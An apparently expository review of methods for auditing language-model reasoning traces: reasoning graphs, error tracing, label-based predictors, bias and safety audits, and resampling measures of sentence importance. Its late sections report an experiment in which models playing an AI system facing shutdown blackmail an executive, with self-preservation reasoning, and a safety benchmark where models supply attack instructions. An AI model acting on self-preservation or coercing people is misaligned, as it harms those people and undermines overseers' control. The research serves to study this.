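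They used these graphs to train a classifier that predicts whether a trace ended in the right answer, using only the graph's structure and not the text. On the DeepSeek traces it was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% for an earlier tree method and 65.9% for a predictor based only on trace length. The advantage over the tree method is about one standard deviation across 11 splits of the data. The arrow types evidently matter a good deal, because accuracy fell to 66.1%, hardly better than length alone, when they removed the types but kept the connections and their strengths.

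Banfi and colleagues then examined which nodes the classifier relied on. For correct traces, it relied mostly on planning steps in the first quarter. For incorrect traces, it relied more often on steps in the middle with many incoming arrows, where the language model was combining several threads. They note that this analysis explains the classifier, not the language model, and does not establish that those steps caused the errors.

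The graphs may also lack many arrows. Three annotators, one of them a Claude model, checked 95 pairs, and their majority agreed with Llama on 85.3%. Llama had called only 19 of the 95 pairs unrelated, and the majority found a relation in three of those. A 62-node trace has 1,891 pairs. If Llama called 1,500 of them unrelated and the same error rate held, more than 200 arrows would be missing. Nineteen pairs are far too few to estimate that rate reliably, but even a low rate would leave many arrows missing.

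Researchers have also merged different traces from the same prompt, since a model often writes nearly the same thing on different attempts. They sampled 1,000 traces per prompt, cut them into short chunks and grouped chunks with the same meaning. Each group became a node, and each trace became a path through the nodes. Across six test prompts, traces averaging 316 tokens became paths averaging 33 nodes. An early version of the grouping method merged any two similar chunks, so long chains of near-matches joined unrelated chunks.

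A coarser version of the graph uses whole strategies as nodes. On the 66666 question, many traces switch back and forth between the two main strategies, decimal conversion and counting bits per digit. An arrow in a merged graph means only that one node came directly after another in some trace. It isn't evidence that the later node used the earlier one.

### What an arrow means

In the other graphs, an arrow records how a person or language model reading the text interprets the connection between two parts of it. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) treats the graph as "an output artifact, not the model's hidden reasoning process". An arrow in its graphs means that answering one sub-question requires the answer to another.

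The test covered nine models and 2,417 questions, each of which takes two to four steps and comes with a correct graph. Given the steps and asked only for the arrows, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached an F1 of 0.994 and Llama-3.1-70B reached 0.899. Llama often skipped intermediate steps, which in the example would mean drawing an arrow from (5) straight to (7) instead of going through (6a). These scores are much higher than ReasoningFlow's 0.646, probably because the graphs have only a few tidy nodes and there is only one label for arrows.

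Even a perfectly drawn graph of this sort leaves open what the model relied on when it wrote each step. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, separate the two kinds of dependence mathematically. Let q be the question, Aᵢ a step, and Sᵢ a minimal set of earlier steps from which a reader could derive it. Then

I(Aᵢ ; all earlier steps | q) = I(Aᵢ ; Sᵢ | q) + I(Aᵢ ; the other earlier steps | q, Sᵢ).

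I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The left side is the model's total dependence on what it has written so far. The first term on the right is the part that the arrows represent, and the second is the rest. Liu, Zhang and Lei count the second term as unfaithful, although some of it must be harmless, as when a model keeps using a symbol or phrase from earlier in the trace.

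For sentence (7) of the example, the set S is (3), (6a) and (6b). Suppose a researcher keeps those three and deletes (4), "Wait, check the leading digit". If the model becomes less likely to write that the number has 19 bits, then (7) depended on (4), even though no arrow joins them and a reader can follow the argument without (4). A researcher has to run the model to find this out. When Lee, Agarwal and colleagues compared their arrows with the influence they measured by blocking attention between steps, the two matched poorly.

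## Auditing reasoning with labels and graphs

Someone auditing a trace wants to know where an error entered, whether the answer depends on it, and whether the trace contains a pattern known to accompany problems. Finding an error in several hundred sentences of prose is slow, and working out whether anything later used it takes even longer.

An auditor who looked only for wrong statements might mark down the whole invented trace about 66666 because of the "20 bits" in sentence (3), even though the model used that figure to reach the right answer.

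### Where errors end up

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues used their ReasoningFlow graphs to check whether a path led from each faulty reasoning step to the final answer. To find the faulty steps, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each step was logically correct, given only the question and the earlier steps within two arrows of it. For three reasoning models on AIME mathematics and GPQA science questions, 79.6% of the faulty steps had no path to the final answer, 6.0% had a path to a correct answer, and 14.4% had a path to a wrong one.

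| Model and questions | Errors flagged | Never reached the answer | Fed a right answer | Led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| QwQ-32B, GPQA | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |

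The headline figures appear to be unweighted averages of these six rows, so the 61 errors in the third row count for as much as the 3,398 in the fourth. If we pool all 8,134 errors instead, 82.8% never reached the answer and 11.2% led to a wrong one. By contrast, when Qwen2.5-32B, which is not a reasoning model, was tested on AIME, 62.7% of its errors led to a wrong answer.

A missing arrow could make a used error look unused, and the automatic arrows were far from perfect, so the researchers read 30 of the errors classed as unused. Three were misclassified because of a missing arrow. In most of the others, the model had switched strategy or corrected itself. Thirty is a small sample, and the true share of misclassified errors could be as high as a quarter, but even then about 60% of all errors would have no connection to the answer. When GPT-5.1 annotated DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces in place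 of the Gemini models, the unused share barely changed, at 89.7%, but the share leading to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that most errors are unused therefore looks reliable, but the split among the rest is less certain.

The error flags are also imperfect. The researchers reviewed 153 flags by hand and found that 94 marked clear errors, 29 marked errors of a sort, and 30 marked steps with no error. They reviewed only flagged steps, so the number of errors Gemini missed is unknown.

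An error count is therefore a poor way to audit a trace. QwQ's 3,398 flagged errors on GPQA come to about 17 per question, so rejecting every trace that contains an error, as some earlier methods did, would probably leave almost none. The count also rises when a model explores more, even if it abandons its bad ideas. And some false statements are deliberate assumptions. The ReasoningFlow graphs contain 161 places where a model assumed something to refute it, and 2,514 where it worked through alternative assumptions one at a time.

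Process reward models are classifiers trained to score individual reasoning steps. Node labels help identify steps that these classifiers mark as wrong but that can't be logical errors. For example, "Let me try another approach" can be a bad idea, but it makes no inference that could be invalid. On these traces, between 24% and 51% of the steps marked as wrong were plans or reflections.

A more sensible procedure is to start at the final answer, follow the arrows backwards, and check each step along the way. This takes less work than checking every step in the text, and it finds the errors that could affect the answer, provided the graph isn't missing any arrows.

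### Doubts and corrections

Models comment on their own work as they reason, and an auditor could use those comments to decide which steps to check. In the same three models' traces, 78.1% of the steps that drew a positive comment ("Looks good") were correct, compared with 66.2% of those that drew an uncertain comment and 45.6% of those the model rejected. The comments are therefore informative but often wrong. The size of the gap also depends on the annotator. On DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, praised steps were correct 29 percentage points more often than rejected ones when Gemini annotated the traces, but only 15 points more often when GPT-5.1 did.

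Corrections look more useful. The models checked intermediate steps about 19 times per trace and complete answers about six times. When a model explicitly replaced an earlier statement, the original was correct 64% of the time and the replacement 84% of the time. Replacements were also more likely than the originals to contribute to a correct final answer (20% against 5%). The 64% figure is oddly high for statements that the models chose to replace. Gemini may have marked some incorrect steps as correct, and the models may have replaced some statements that were already right.

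ReasonOps (Lee, Queen and Zou) also found that backtracking is usually small in scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted 1,294 backtracking segments from GPQA traces by how much the reasoning model was reconsidering. In 85.4% of them, the reasoning model only rechecked a local detail, such as one calculation. It reopened part of the problem in 12.8% and gave up its strategy in 1.6%, so an auditor who reads every "wait" as a change of plan will almost always be wrong.

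### What label patterns predict

ReasonOps labels can be used without checking any step, by training a predictor on the sequence of labels and testing whether it can tell traces that end in a correct answer from traces that don't.

The usual score for such a predictor is the AUC, short for area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one:

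AUC = P(correct trace scores higher) + ½ · P(the scores are equal).

Suppose three correct traces score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The correct trace scores higher in five of the six correct-incorrect pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect predictor has an AUC of 1. Lee, Queen and Zou calculated the AUC separately for each problem and averaged the results. If they had pooled traces from all the problems, a predictor could have done well just by separating hard problems from easy ones.

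Their predictor is a small neural network, with about 800,000 parameters, that reads nothing but the labels. Its within-problem AUC was 0.701 overall and 0.801 on AIME. From the first half of a trace it reached 0.664, and from the first tenth 0.605. Counting the segments that start with "wait" gave 0.600, and trace length gave almost nothing. Asking the model that wrote the trace whether its own answer was right gave 0.512, hardly better than a coin toss. ("Overall" covers six of the eight benchmarks. They left out one partly because the labels predicted almost nothing there, and another because running code decides what counts as correct.)

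An AUC of 0.701 is too low to justify accepting or rejecting an answer, though it might help to decide which questions to retry. It may also overstate how well the labels capture reasoning quality. The attempts at each problem came from 12 different models, and a related classifier, which also saw the opening phrases, correctly identified the model behind a trace 79.9% of the time. A predictor can therefore score better by recognising a strong model's style, without learning anything about good reasoning. Lee, Queen and Zou acknowledge that label frequencies partly capture the habits of particular models. Comparing several attempts by the same model would be a better test.

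The meaning of a pattern can also change with the difficulty of the problem. One measure is the share of segments that push ahead (inferring, for example) minus the share that hesitate or speculate. On problems that more than two thirds of the models solved, this difference was 44.2 percentage points in correct traces and 7.5 in incorrect ones. On problems that fewer than a third solved, it was 30.4 and 34.9, so it barely distinguished correct traces from incorrect ones. An auditor can therefore treat hesitation as a warning sign on easy problems but can learn very little from it on hard ones.

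### Models that write in a checkable format

The audits above depend on labels that somebody adds afterwards, and some of those labels are wrong. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a model to name its steps as it writes. Each step looks like a Python function call and includes the step's name, inputs and output. The names come from a short list for the task. The model writes the outputs itself rather than getting them by running code, so the format can hold any kind of reasoning.

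They started from Qwen2.5-7B, trained it on traces that Claude models had written in this format, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the right format. The format didn't reduce accuracy on the tasks in the training mix, where the model averaged 73.2%, against 70.5% for the same base model trained similarly on ordinary reasoning text.

The audits concern medical calculations. The model reads a note about a patient and either applies a formula or works out a risk score from a list of rules, each worth points if the patient meets it. In a rule task, the trace should contain a step that lists the rules, followed by steps for each rule that look up the patient's data, decide whether the rule applies and add the points. A few lines of code can count these steps and detect a skipped rule, such as when the model lists four rules but evaluates only three.

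| Task | Handwritten check | Traces that failed | Accuracy if failed | Accuracy if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | one data lookup per rule | 13.2% | 22% | 46% |
| Rules | one evaluation per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules | points added up correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas | answer formatted well | 22.0% | 77% | 86% |
| Formulas | arithmetic exactly right | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

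The three checks on rule tasks pick out worse traces, and the differences are statistically significant. The arithmetic check on formula tasks failed almost half of the traces, but failing it had no bearing on accuracy. The check requires exact equality, while the benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance, so the check mostly caught errors too small to matter.

Passing a check is also weak evidence that the answer is right. More than half of the rule-task traces that passed any one of these checks still had the wrong answer. Leng and colleagues compare their checks to software tests, which can miss whatever the programmer didn't think to test. In an extreme case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a related model that they prompted to use the format, wrote the proper steps in the proper order but carried them out badly. On rule tasks, it failed each structural check in fewer than 5% of traces but got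 only 31.1% of the answers right.

Their other method needs no handwritten rules. It throws away the contents of the steps, keeps the sequence of names, and asks how typical that sequence is. The simplest version estimates how common each name is across all the traces and multiplies these frequencies together:

P(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) · p(s₂) · … · p(sₙ).

More elaborate versions use pairs or triples of consecutive names, or a hidden Markov model, in which the writer moves between a few unobserved states that each make certain steps more likely. None of them uses data on which answers were correct. The audit then ranks the traces by probability, passes the top third, fails the bottom third and gives no verdict on the rest.

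On formula tasks, with one of the hidden Markov models, 97% of the most typical traces had the right answer, against 72% of the least typical. On rule tasks, the figures for the simplest version were 57% and 32%. The simplest version did about as well as most of the others, which suggests that the order of the steps adds little. The score may also partly measure length, because longer traces multiply more factors together and so tend to get lower probabilities.

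A typical trace is not always a good one. Leng and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 3.5 to use the format on rule tasks, and it was right 38.7% of the time. Its most typical traces were less accurate than its least typical ones (about 33% against 46%). The reversal was not statistically significant, but it makes sense that a model's usual approach to a task might be wrong if it usually gets the task wrong.

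Compared with labelling afterwards, the fixed format makes the boundaries and names of steps unambiguous, and checking them takes almost no effort. But somebody has to devise a vocabulary and a set of checks for each task, which is reasonable for a clinic that runs the same calculation thousands of times and much less so for open-ended questions. The model also applies the labels itself, so a step called "check_rule" may not contain any checking.

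### Auditing for bias and unsafe reasoning

Some audits look for objectionable conduct, whether or not the logic holds. Ramineni and colleagues labelled whole traces for signs of biased reasoning. Their multiple-choice questions were about people from different social groups and always included "unknown" as an option. They counted an answer as biased only if it was wrong and matched the stereotype the question was testing. By this measure, 0.72% of the answers from two Qwen3 models were biased.

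The best predictor of a biased answer was overthinking, which the scheme defines as excessive doubt or complexity, including going back to the same options more than three times. An unsupported assumption about a group did not significantly predict bias overall, though its effect was much larger when the question left out the information needed to answer it. When a trace combined overthinking with such an assumption, or with outside claims about a demographic group, up to 30% of the answers were biased, more than 40 times the usual rate. An auditor who flagged every trace with this combination would still be wrong at least 70% of the time.

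Ramineni and colleagues then put the most telling behaviours into a prompt for a language-model judge. The audited model answered each question eight times, the judge removed the traces that seemed likely to lead to bias, and a majority vote over the remaining answers decided the final one. Compared with a vote over all eight answers, this cut Llama-3-8B's biased answers from 12.4% to 7.4% and raised its accuracy from 72.6% to 77.3%. The gains for Qwen3-4B were smaller. Since a trace usually builds towards an answer, the judge may sometimes have recognised a stereotyped answer rather than bad reasoning.

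*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,128 harmful requests to 19 reasoning models and used GPT-4o to split the traces into chunks. GPT-4o assigned each chunk one of six labels, such as inferring what the user wants, noting a legal or ethical problem, or giving directly harmful content. Human annotators agreed with 89% of the labels. In a typical safe trace, the model infers what the user wants, notes the problem and turns to a safe alternative. An unsafe trace typically moves straight from inferring what the user wants to giving harmful content, though a warning may follow.

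Across the 19 models in Gao and colleagues' study, those with a larger share of harmful content in their traces tended to give riskier final answers, with a rank correlation of 0.92. This correlation compares averages for whole models, so it doesn't establish how well one harmful trace predicts the answer that follows it. Gao and colleagues also conclude that risk is concentrated near the end of unsafe traces, but their evidence is indirect. In riskier models, a position-weighted risk score for the trace matched the risk of the answer less closely, which could have other causes.

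Their results show why an audit shouldn't rely only on a reassuring label. On cybersecurity and privacy requests, the models often recognised that the user was planning an attack, but still gave more usable instructions than in any other category.

### Tools for reading traces

Many flags are wrong, so a person usually has to look at the trace. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool to help with this. It labels sentences with Bogdan and colleagues' eight functions, links each checkable claim to its premises, and looks for factual and logical errors. It checks factual claims with a web search. For logical claims, a language model translates the step into formal logic, and a program called Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows. The screen shows the steps along a line, with red arcs from each error to the steps it affects.

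On 13 traces that people had annotated sentence by sentence, the detector found 80.1% of the errors, but only 30.6% of its flags were correct. GPT-5, asked only whether each sentence was wrong, found fewer errors (65.8%), but more of its flags were correct (43.2%). Chen and colleagues chose this trade-off deliberately, arguing that a person can dismiss a false alarm more easily than find an error that nobody flagged. However, a reviewer using the detector would have to dismiss about seven of every ten flags.

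Sixteen people tried the tool on two traces. One, a mathematics undergraduate, started at the wrong answer of a 97-step calculation and followed the red path back to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Another noticed that a model had given a baseball statistic with "I'm not sure" attached, then reused it as an established fact. The participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but nobody did the same tasks with plain text, so the ratings don't show how much the tool helped. One participant complained that when too many lines crossed, it was impossible to see which steps were connected.

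*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) did make that comparison. The tool has Gemini 2.5 Pro group a DeepSeek-R1 trace into four phases, from defining the problem to the final answer, and summarise each one. Readers can open a phase to see the original text. Eighteen people read traces as nested blocks, as a timeline and as raw text, in varying order. They understood the model's reasoning more accurately with either layout than with the raw text, and felt that it took less effort. Felder and colleagues had also tried a diagram of nodes and arrows on four experts, but dropped it because most of them preferred a clear reading order. The tool does not look for errors, so the study did not test whether it helps readers catch mistakes in a trace.

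All of these audits assess only what the model wrote, whether a program, a language model or a person reads it. A well-formed trace passes even if it leaves out what drove the answer. Macar and colleagues' traces ended at the professor's wrong option without mentioning the professor. A careful auditor might at least have found a faulty step in the argument for that option, but there might have been none to find if the professor had favoured the right one.

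## Measuring a segment's influence by resampling

Researchers have to rerun a model to find out what it would have answered had it written something else in place of a given sentence. Bogdan and colleagues developed their measure in three stages, and it is easiest to understand in that order.

### Forcing an early answer

The simplest approach is to interrupt the model after a sentence and make it answer by appending "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of an answer box. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times after every sentence. A sentence's forced-answer importance is how much the distribution of answers changes from just before the sentence to just after it.

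This takes little compute because each sample is only a few tokens long, and researchers still use it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a version of it to score whole traces. It cuts the trace after each token, forces an answer, and compares the probability of the model's eventual answer at that point with the probability after the full trace. The score is the average of these differences.

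The problem is that early steps get almost no credit. In the real trace about 66666, the model has already written "20 bits" when it suggests, in sentence 13, converting the number to decimal. If we interrupt it just before that sentence, it can only use its estimate of five digits times four bits. Interrupting it just after adds only the intention to convert, and forced answers at this point are never right. The model first writes "19 bits" in sentence 41, so the credit goes to the calculations shortly before that. But by then it has already written 419,430 and the neighbouring powers of two, so any other answer would be surprising.

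### Letting the model finish

The second stage is to let the model carry on reasoning. For each sentence, Bogdan and colleagues compared 100 rollouts from the prefix that ends just before it with 100 from the prefix that ends just after it. In the first group, the model writes a fresh sentence at that position and continues from there. In the second group, the original sentence is always in place. (One batch per gap between sentences is enough, since the rollouts that start after sentence 12 can serve as "with sentence 12" and also as "without sentence 13".)

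Sentence 13 now looks very different. The share of rollouts that reach the right answer declines steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model settles on 20 bits, and then jumps at sentence 13.

However, a fresh sentence often means the same as the original. For example, one of the five printed alternatives to sentence 13 also suggests trying decimal first. Suppose 80% of rollouts end in 19 with the original sentence, but only 40% do with a sentence that means something different. If 80 of the 100 fresh sentences are paraphrases of the original, about 72% of their rollouts end in 19. That is close to 80%, so the original sentence looks unimportant even though the answer depends heavily on it.

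The third stage is therefore to discard the paraphrases. Bogdan and colleagues used a small embedding model to turn each sentence into a vector, then calculated the cosine similarity between the original and its replacement, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They kept only the rollouts whose replacement had a similarity below 0.8.

### The formula

Counterfactual importance is defined as

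importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ].

Sᵢ is the original sentence at position i, and Tᵢ is the sentence the model writes there when it starts again from the prefix before it. The sign ≉ means "differs in meaning from", and the vertical bar means "given that". A stands for the final answer of a rollout that keeps Sᵢ, and A′ for the final answer of a rollout that has Tᵢ instead. D_KL is the KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the possible answers a, it is

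D_KL[P ‖ Q] = Σₐ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) ).

In the example above, the answers 19 and 20 have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 with the sentence, and 0.4 and 0.6 with replacements that differ in meaning. So the importance is

0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.8) + 0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.2) = −0.277 + 0.659 ≈ 0.38 nats.

(A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.) Without the filter, the 72% from the diluted batch gives only 0.018. Bogdan and colleagues say that the unfiltered measure may overstate the importance of sentences that the model keeps rewriting in similar words, but dilution makes the measure understate importance.

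The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them in the example gives 0.33 instead of 0.38. The measure also doesn't distinguish sentences that make the right answer more likely from those that make it less likely, since the result would be 0.38 whether 19 or 20 was correct.

### Noise, and answers that never occur

Two batches of rollouts from exactly the same distribution will differ a little by chance, and KL divergence can't be negative, so chance always pushes the measured importance up. If k answers each occur reasonably often, and the two batches contain n and m rollouts, the average value from chance alone is roughly

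(k − 1)/2 · (1/n + 1/m).

With 100 rollouts in each batch, that is 0.01 for two answers and 0.04 for five. If the filter leaves only ten replacements, these rise to about 0.06 and 0.22. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning. Even the example's 0.38 would have a standard error of about 0.13 with 100 rollouts on each side.

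Rare answers cause a bigger problem. Suppose all 100 rollouts with the original sentence end in 19, while five of the 100 without it end in 20. The formula then divides by zero, and the importance is infinite. A common fix is to add a small amount to every count, but the result depends heavily on the amount. Adding 1 gives an importance of 0.06, while adding 0.01 gives 0.26. *Outcome Rewards* avoids the problem by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and is at most ln 2 (about 0.69). The divergence here is 0.018.

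### Planning and doubt against calculation

The experiment covered the ten hard mathematics problems and twenty traces already described. The traces all came from one distilled model, meaning one trained to imitate a larger model's output. Bogdan and colleagues stopped measuring once more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer, since anything after that point could have little influence on the answer.

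When they forced the model to answer, calculation sentences shifted the distribution of answers most. Counterfactual importance instead ranked planning and uncertainty management above calculation and fact retrieval. Among the rarer categories, sentences that set up the problem scored fairly high, self-checking scored lower, and final answers scored lowest of all. They got a similar ordering with a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This is somewhat reassuring, but both models learned from DeepSeek-R1's output and both tests used the same ten questions.

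The two rankings are compatible because a calculation can be necessary for the answer and still have low counterfactual importance if the model will do it anyway. If the model has just said that it will compute each term and we remove "6×65536=393216", it will almost certainly compute that term in its next sentence or the one after. Bogdan and colleagues found that calculation sentences were usually replaced by other calculations, and that a smaller share of their replacements differed in meaning than for planning or uncertainty sentences. Planning sentences were more often replaced by a different kind of sentence. Sentences therefore tend to have high importance at points where the model could easily have done something else.

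Position may also explain some of the difference, because the categories appear at different places in the trace. A sentence near the start comes before almost all of the solution, while a final answer comes, on average, about nine tenths of the way through. With twenty traces, it is hard to separate the effect of a sentence's function from the effect of its position.

### What counts as a different meaning

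The similarity threshold affects these results. Bogdan and colleagues chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between original and replacement sentences in their data, so half of the replacements across the whole dataset count as different by construction. Half would have counted as different even if the model had mostly produced paraphrases, and half would have been discarded even if it had mostly changed its reasoning.

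A modest filtering error can change the result a lot. In the running example, suppose 50 of the 100 replacements differ in meaning and 50 are paraphrases. A filter that keeps only the 50 that differ gives an importance of 0.38, while a slightly looser one that lets in 25 paraphrases as well gives 0.18.

Embedding models of this sort mostly reflect wording and topic, so they would probably treat "the number of bits is 19" and "the number of bits is 20" as the same sentence. If the model makes a calculation error in only some rollouts, the filter is likely to discard exactly the rollouts in which the calculation came out differently, which would make calculations look less important than they are. The planning result may well hold despite this, but someone should check it with a comparison that treats different numbers as different meanings, for example by asking a language model whether the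 sentences make the same claim.

### From one sentence to another

Rollouts also contain the sentences on the way to the answer, so the same data can show whether one sentence makes a later one more likely. Bogdan and colleagues define the importance of sentence Sᵢ for a later sentence F as

importance(Sᵢ → F) = P(F appears | Sᵢ kept) − P(F appears | Sᵢ replaced by something different).

F counts as appearing in a rollout if any sentence there has a similarity of more than 0.8 to F. The result ranges from −1 to 1, so unlike the KL measure it can be negative.

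In one of their examples, the model works out how many more 4s than 8s it takes to print the page numbers of a 488-page book. It counts 187 fours and 98 eights and writes "So, the difference is 187 − 98 = 89." That sentence raises the probability of "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 0.24, which in turn raises by 0.32 the probability that the model will go through its steps again. Other sentences make later ones less likely. For example, the line that adds up the fours lowers the probability of a later recheck of the hundreds place by 0.22.

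When that recheck happens, it raises the probability of the trace's final answer by 0.41, but that answer is wrong. The model had missed a 4 in the units place, where there are 49, not 48, so the difference should be 90. It rechecked the hundreds place, which was already correct.

The larger effects in this example are reliable, but many of the small ones are not. The difference between two shares based on 100 rollouts each has a standard error of up to 0.07, and more after filtering. Bogdan and colleagues also mention influences of 0.06 and 0.11, which could easily be noise. They show the 32 most important sentences of this trace, which form 496 pairs, and a couple of dozen of those pairs could show differences of 0.14 or more by chance.

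These numbers also combine direct and indirect influence. If sentence 12 leads to 16, and 16 leads to 40, 12 will appear to influence 40 even if the model doesn't use 12 when it writes 40. To isolate direct effects, the same researchers blocked the model's attention to a sentence instead.

### Ideas that come back

Removing a sentence doesn't always remove its idea. The reasons that led the model to write it are still in the prefix, and they can lead the model to the same idea a few sentences later. In the 66666 trace, the model already writes in sentence 12 that it should check its result "by actually converting the number". If we replace sentence 13 with a remark about the first digit, the model may still convert the number to decimal by sentence 16. We then count that rollout as one without the idea, even though the idea still affected it, so we underestimate the importance of sentence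 13.

Macar and colleagues deal with this by repeating the removal:

1. Cut the trace just before the target sentence and have the model write the rest again.
2. Search the new text for the sentence most similar to the target.
3. If its similarity is above the threshold, cut just before that sentence and have the model continue from there.
4. Repeat until nothing similar turns up, or until a fixed limit.

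The sentence's resilience is the number of times its content comes back before the model stops producing it. Suppose the plan to convert to decimal returns at sentence 16. We cut there, and it returns at sentence 21. We cut again, and it does not return, so its resilience is 2.

They then define a stricter measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ].

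The stricter measure differs from the ordinary one only in its condition. It requires every sentence from position i onward, not just the replacement at position i, to differ in meaning from the original sentence.

This fixes the underestimate but introduces a selection effect. Whether an idea comes up again depends on how the rest of the rollout goes, so choosing rollouts by its absence partly chooses them by their outcome. For example, a rollout that never contains anything like "The plan is to send Kyle a threatening email" is very unlikely to end with a threatening email. The stricter measure will therefore give that sentence a high score almost automatically, even if writing it made no difference. Short rollouts also have fewer chances to bring the idea back.

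### The blackmail experiment

Macar and colleagues used both measures on a scenario adapted from earlier Anthropic research. The model plays Alex, an AI system at a fictional consulting firm. It reads the company's email and learns that an executive named Kyle will wipe Alex at five o'clock, that nobody else can stop this, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair. Their reasoning often contains lines such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader would naturally take as the motive.

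The researchers tested four open-weight reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, a Llama model adapted by Nvidia, and DeepSeek-R1. They collected 20 traces per model that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts for each sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the outcomes into six kinds, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled the sentences with categories made for this scenario, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, planning and self-preservation.

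Ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every category, but resilience and counterfactual++ importance differed. Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four removals, and their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences scored higher, though the selection effect could explain some or all of the difference.

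The same selection effect makes the self-preservation result more convincing. A model can blackmail Kyle without mentioning its own survival, so selecting rollouts that don't mention it doesn't rule out blackmail in advance. In those rollouts, the models evidently still produced much the same mix of outcomes.

Even so, averages of 0.001 to 0.003 are oddly small. Two batches of 100 rollouts from one distribution over two outcomes would differ by about 0.01 through chance. Smaller averages are hard to get from raw counts unless nearly all the rollouts at those points ended the same way, or the researchers smoothed or pooled the counts. If the outcome was nearly fixed by then, no sentence at that point could have had much effect, whatever it was about. A nearly fixed outcome is more likely here because all the traces were chosen for ending in blackmail. Knowing how often the models blackmailed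 Kyle from the prefix just before each self-preservation sentence would help check this.

Macar and colleagues conclude that these sentences work more as after-the-fact justification than as causes. Their data show that the sentences have little causal effect better than they show that the sentences are justifications. A sentence can only justify a decision after the fact if the decision came earlier, and a low score is just as compatible with a passing remark that the model makes before it decides and then doesn't use. The blackmail rate before the sentence can distinguish the two cases. If it is already high, the sentence may be a justification, and if it is low and stays low, the sentence is inert.

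The result also doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive. After the researchers remove the sentence, the prompt still contains the emails about the wipe and any earlier remarks about the five o'clock deadline, which the labelling scheme puts under "urgency". The model could be acting to avoid the shutdown without saying so, or after saying so in other words. A more direct test would be to rewrite the emails so that Alex faces no shutdown but has another reason to pressure Kyle.

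Macar and colleagues call this a null finding, say that it isn't definitive, and point out that their measures treat the model as a black box. They also argue that a model facing a complicated situation usually has to write down the goals it is working with, so the fact that such statements change nothing is some evidence against the goal. That argument seems reasonable, but here the goal is barely more complicated than the emails themselves, so the model may not need to write it down.

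### Which parts of a solution make progress

KL divergence registers any change in the answers, including a change from one wrong answer to another. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, look only at progress towards the correct answer. They define the potential of a prefix as the probability that the model will reach the correct answer when it continues from that prefix, and estimate it as the share of correct answers among 128 rollouts.

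They plotted the potential along traces from six models on the 2024 AIME problems. The figures below cover only traces that ended correctly, on problems that the model sometimes got wrong. An "insight" is a sharp rise within a short stretch of text, a "tangent" is a sharp drop, and a "late spike" is a rise at the very end after the potential has stayed close to zero.

| Model | Reasoning model | Insights | Tangents | Late spike | Steady rise |
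|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | no | 40% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 62% | 9.5% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 46% | 33% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | no | 37% | 40% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | yes | 55% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 36% | 18% | 0% | 36% |

In the table, both Llama models have more tangents than Qwen3-32B, which doesn't really support Bachmann and colleagues' claim that tangents are more common in reasoning models. The table does show that progress is uneven, since fewer than half of each model's successful traces rose steadily.

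They also prove that the potential, averaged over all correct traces, never falls from one token to the next. This follows from selecting only correct traces, and would hold even if each step were chosen by pure luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success and its next step is equally likely to raise this to 80% or lower it to 20%. Over all traces, the average stays at 50%. But four fifths of the traces that end correctly took the good step, so their average after the step is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

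The individual traces are more informative. In one, Qwen2.5-7B tries a standard inequality on a geometry problem about a box, but the bound is too loose and the potential drops. The potential recovers when the model deduces that two of the sides must be equal, and again when it finds the root of a cubic equation. A person might struggle with these steps too. The potential then rises sharply at a simple piece of arithmetic that this model gets wrong on most attempts. In another trace, a small Qwen model derives and solves a system of equations with little change in its potential, and the hard part is substituting the result back in.

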